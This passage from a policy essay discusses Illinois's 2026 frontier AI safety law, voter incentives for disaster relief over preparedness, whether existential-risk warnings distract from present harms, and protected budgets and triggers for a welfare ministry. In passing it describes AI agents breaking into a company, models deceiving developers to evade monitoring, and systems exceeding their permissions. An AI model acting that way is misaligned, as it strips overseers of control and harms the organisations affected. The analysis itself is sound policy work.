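Illinois chose a narrower target. In July 2026 it became the third American state, after California and New York, to pass a comprehensive safety law for frontier AI (the most powerful models), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

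To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their methods work. That description slightly overstates the change. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits test compliance with the companies' own standards, so a company that sets itself an easy standard can pass.

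In Bovens's terms, the law creates a forum that can question AI developers but has little power to impose consequences on them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company under the audit rule, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity from a bad audit may matter more than the fine.

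The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Robodebt would fall outside this definition because it involved many separate debts and no frontier model. The law therefore makes AI companies more accountable for sudden disasters but does not help a claimant who wants to challenge a decision.

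Some sudden failures could also fall outside its reporting rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts by itself only if it kills or injures someone, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody. The break-in might have qualified under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A rule that covered serious near misses would do more to help prevent the first disaster.

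The law also shows how security and openness can conflict. Incident reports and unredacted audits are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the public will see only anonymised totals, first in a report due by January 2029. Hiding weaknesses that attackers could exploit is reasonable, but Robodebt continued partly because tribunal rulings against it stayed out of public view. Legislators should at least ensure that someone outside the agency can read the full files.

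### Disaster relief wins more votes than preparation

Governments have a political reason to neglect both risks until something goes wrong. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year. When relief spending in a county rose, the president's party did better there. An increase from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share, and it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

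Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle. They put the total benefit at about $15, after allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things such as flood defences. These are averages, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project would probably achieve less than the most urgent ones already had. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief but only $195 million on preparedness.

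The votes came from relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, had no clear effect. Automated decisions could easily lead to a similar pattern. Robodebt's victims received individual refunds, but nobody gets a payment when a reviewer stops a wrongful debt. If voters respond as they do after floods, a minister will gain more from compensating the victims of a scandal than from preventing it. The comparison is only suggestive, since no one has repeated the study for AI failures.

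Voters may not be as short-sighted as these results imply. In national surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024), most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Most also preferred prevention to relief and said they would reward candidates who provided prevention. To check whether voters act on these views, Gilens and colleagues looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed as often as other measures did.

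The two studies are compatible. Voters can't reward spending they have never heard of, and prevented floods don't make the news. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which legislators typically believed that voters cared more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. The welfare ministry could therefore make its reviewers easier to defend by publishing how many wrongful debts they stop each month. The emergency planners have no such monthly figure, but they could publish the results of their drills.

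Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that resilience is neglected partly because it needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the president, acting alone, can impose some restrictions on AI companies. They note that even where both camps agree, as on transparency and auditing, the US federal government has not yet taken concrete action.

### Whether one danger distracts from the other

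Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of taking attention that its own problem needs. One accusation is that talk of superintelligence protects companies from scrutiny. An article in The Wire Science asks why the people who profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction, and suggests that warning of a hypothetical threat is far easier for them than dealing with the harm their products already do. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how public debate treats such risks, disputes the editorial.

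The opposite accusation is that attention to present harms delays preparation for worse ones. AI Futures Project claims that at major AI conferences, papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It therefore objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to give more research money to the risks of normal AI. It also argues that societies regularly regret acting late, as they have on antibiotic resistance and climate change. AI Futures Project also wrote that no law against catastrophic misalignment had passed when its essay appeared, but three American states now have laws that cover systems evading their developers' control.

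The best test of the first accusation is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments during 2024, they divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into groups. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about harms AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

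The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

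So reading about one danger does not seem to distract people from the other, at least in a single session. The experiments do not show what years of coverage would do, and they took place before AI agents had broken into a real company. They also do not show that warnings of extinction move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. Some of them work for a campaign group, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

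Public concern also differs from money and legislative time because a person can worry more about both risks at once, while a committee with twenty days for AI bills has only eight left after spending twelve on one risk. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how governments divide budgets or parliamentary time, so their results cannot settle whether one risk distracts governments from the other.

Healy and Malhotra's figures show that a government's focus on one threat can reduce its spending on another. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government shifted its priorities towards terrorism. Its spending on natural disaster preparedness, excluding firefighting, fell by two thirds, from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 one. The total rose to $3.55 if new grants to fire departments are included, though most of those grants had more to do with terrorism.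 This is one case from another field, but it concerns spending rather than opinions.

The Illinois law is mixed evidence about AI companies' motives. According to the NYU Stern Center, New York dropped a similar audit requirement after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, and much of the industry also fought the Illinois law. Fear of catastrophe therefore produced duties that many companies opposed, rather than simply protecting them. But those duties concern rare disasters, and the law stops Illinois towns and cities from regulating AI. A critic could reasonably say that a company gives up little by accepting an audit of its plans for catastrophe if its everyday products face no new rules.

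### Minimums and protected budgets

The American figures suggest that a government should decide in advance which resources it will not divert to a crisis. It can do so in four steps: set a minimum level of resources for each risk, protect those minimums from crisis spending, allocate the rest by marginal value, and set the triggers and dates for revising the plan.

A minimum should be the smallest team that can still do useful work and notice when things are getting worse. In the welfare ministry, six reviewers spending 20 minutes on each file could read 126 files a day. If the software gets 1% of cases wrong, the reviewers would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one error each day. Four planners might be enough to run the shutdown drills and keep the instructions up to date. That leaves ten of the twenty posts to assign.

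The ministry should give each remaining post to whichever team would gain more from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the nth reviewer adds 30/n units of benefit (30 for the first, 15 for the second) and the nth planner adds 10/n. The best division of twenty posts is then fifteen reviewers and five planners, because the last person in each team adds 2 units and moving anyone would lower the total. If new evidence doubled the estimated benefit of each planner, the best division would be twelve reviewers and eight planners. The ministry would move three people rather than abolish one of the teams.

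Protected minimums matter most just after a crisis. A minister might want to give all twenty posts to reviewers when the newspapers are full of stories about wrongful debts, or to planners after a cyberattack. With minimums in place, the minister could assign only ten of the posts this way. Minimums also limit how badly the ministry can do if its forecast is wrong, much as dividing the budget did in the regret table. Sahoo's simulations also support protected budgets, although the American spending record is better evidence.

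A protected budget can, however, keep a useless team going. The ministry can reduce this problem by keeping the minimums small and letting them expire unless someone renews them. If an emergency is so severe that the ministry needs everybody, the minister should have to suspend the minimums openly and name the date they return.

### Triggers and review dates

A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that changes a plan or a budget. Choosing it beforehand makes it harder for officials to explain away bad news. Each trigger needs a numerical threshold, a response and a person with the authority to carry it out.

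| Risk | Example trigger | Response | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion of accountability | The average appeal takes more than six months | Stop automating new types of decision and add reviewers | A charity tells claimants about their rights, and more of them appeal |
| Sudden loss of control | Twice in a year, an operator anywhere takes over a day to stop an AI system that exceeds its permissions | Move posts to planning and cut the access that AI systems have | New reporting rules reveal incidents that companies used to hide |
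| Labour shock | For three months running, more people lose jobs than find them | Hire claims officers and extend unemployment support | An ordinary recession has the same effect |

In the first case, a longer queue could mean that accountability is improving, because people who would once have given up are now appealing. The ministry should check how many people have appealed as well as how long they wait. The second trigger could also fail to activate when it should, because a company with poor monitoring may have no incidents to report. A false alarm about jobs would matter less, because people who lose their wages in an ordinary recession need support too.

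Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a monthly measurement has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by accident, and the errors are independent from month to month, it has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Requiring two bad months in a row would cut that to under 3% but delay the response by a month. That delay is acceptable for a queue of appeals, but it would be a poor choice for an AI system that is ignoring instructions, because waiting might do much more harm than pausing the system unnecessarily.

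It also matters who decides whether a trigger has been met. The European Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties to a trigger. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that suitable standards or guidelines were available, and those for products after twelve. If the confirmation never came, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The final law kept only those dates. The trigger would have brought protection earlier if the standards had been ready early, but it depended on the Commission's own declaration. The backstop dates were a sensible precaution, and the ministry could copy them by setting a date on which its response begins unless someone shows that it is unnecessary.

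Triggers can only detect problems that somebody anticipated, so the ministry also needs fixed dates for reconsidering the whole plan, including the triggers and the minimums. The Illinois law requires large developers to review their safety plans at least once a year, and from 2029 it requires the state's emergency management agency to report every January on incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. A yearly review is probably about right for the ministry too, because new staff need months to become useful, and reassigning people after every new forecast would leave it without a trained team.
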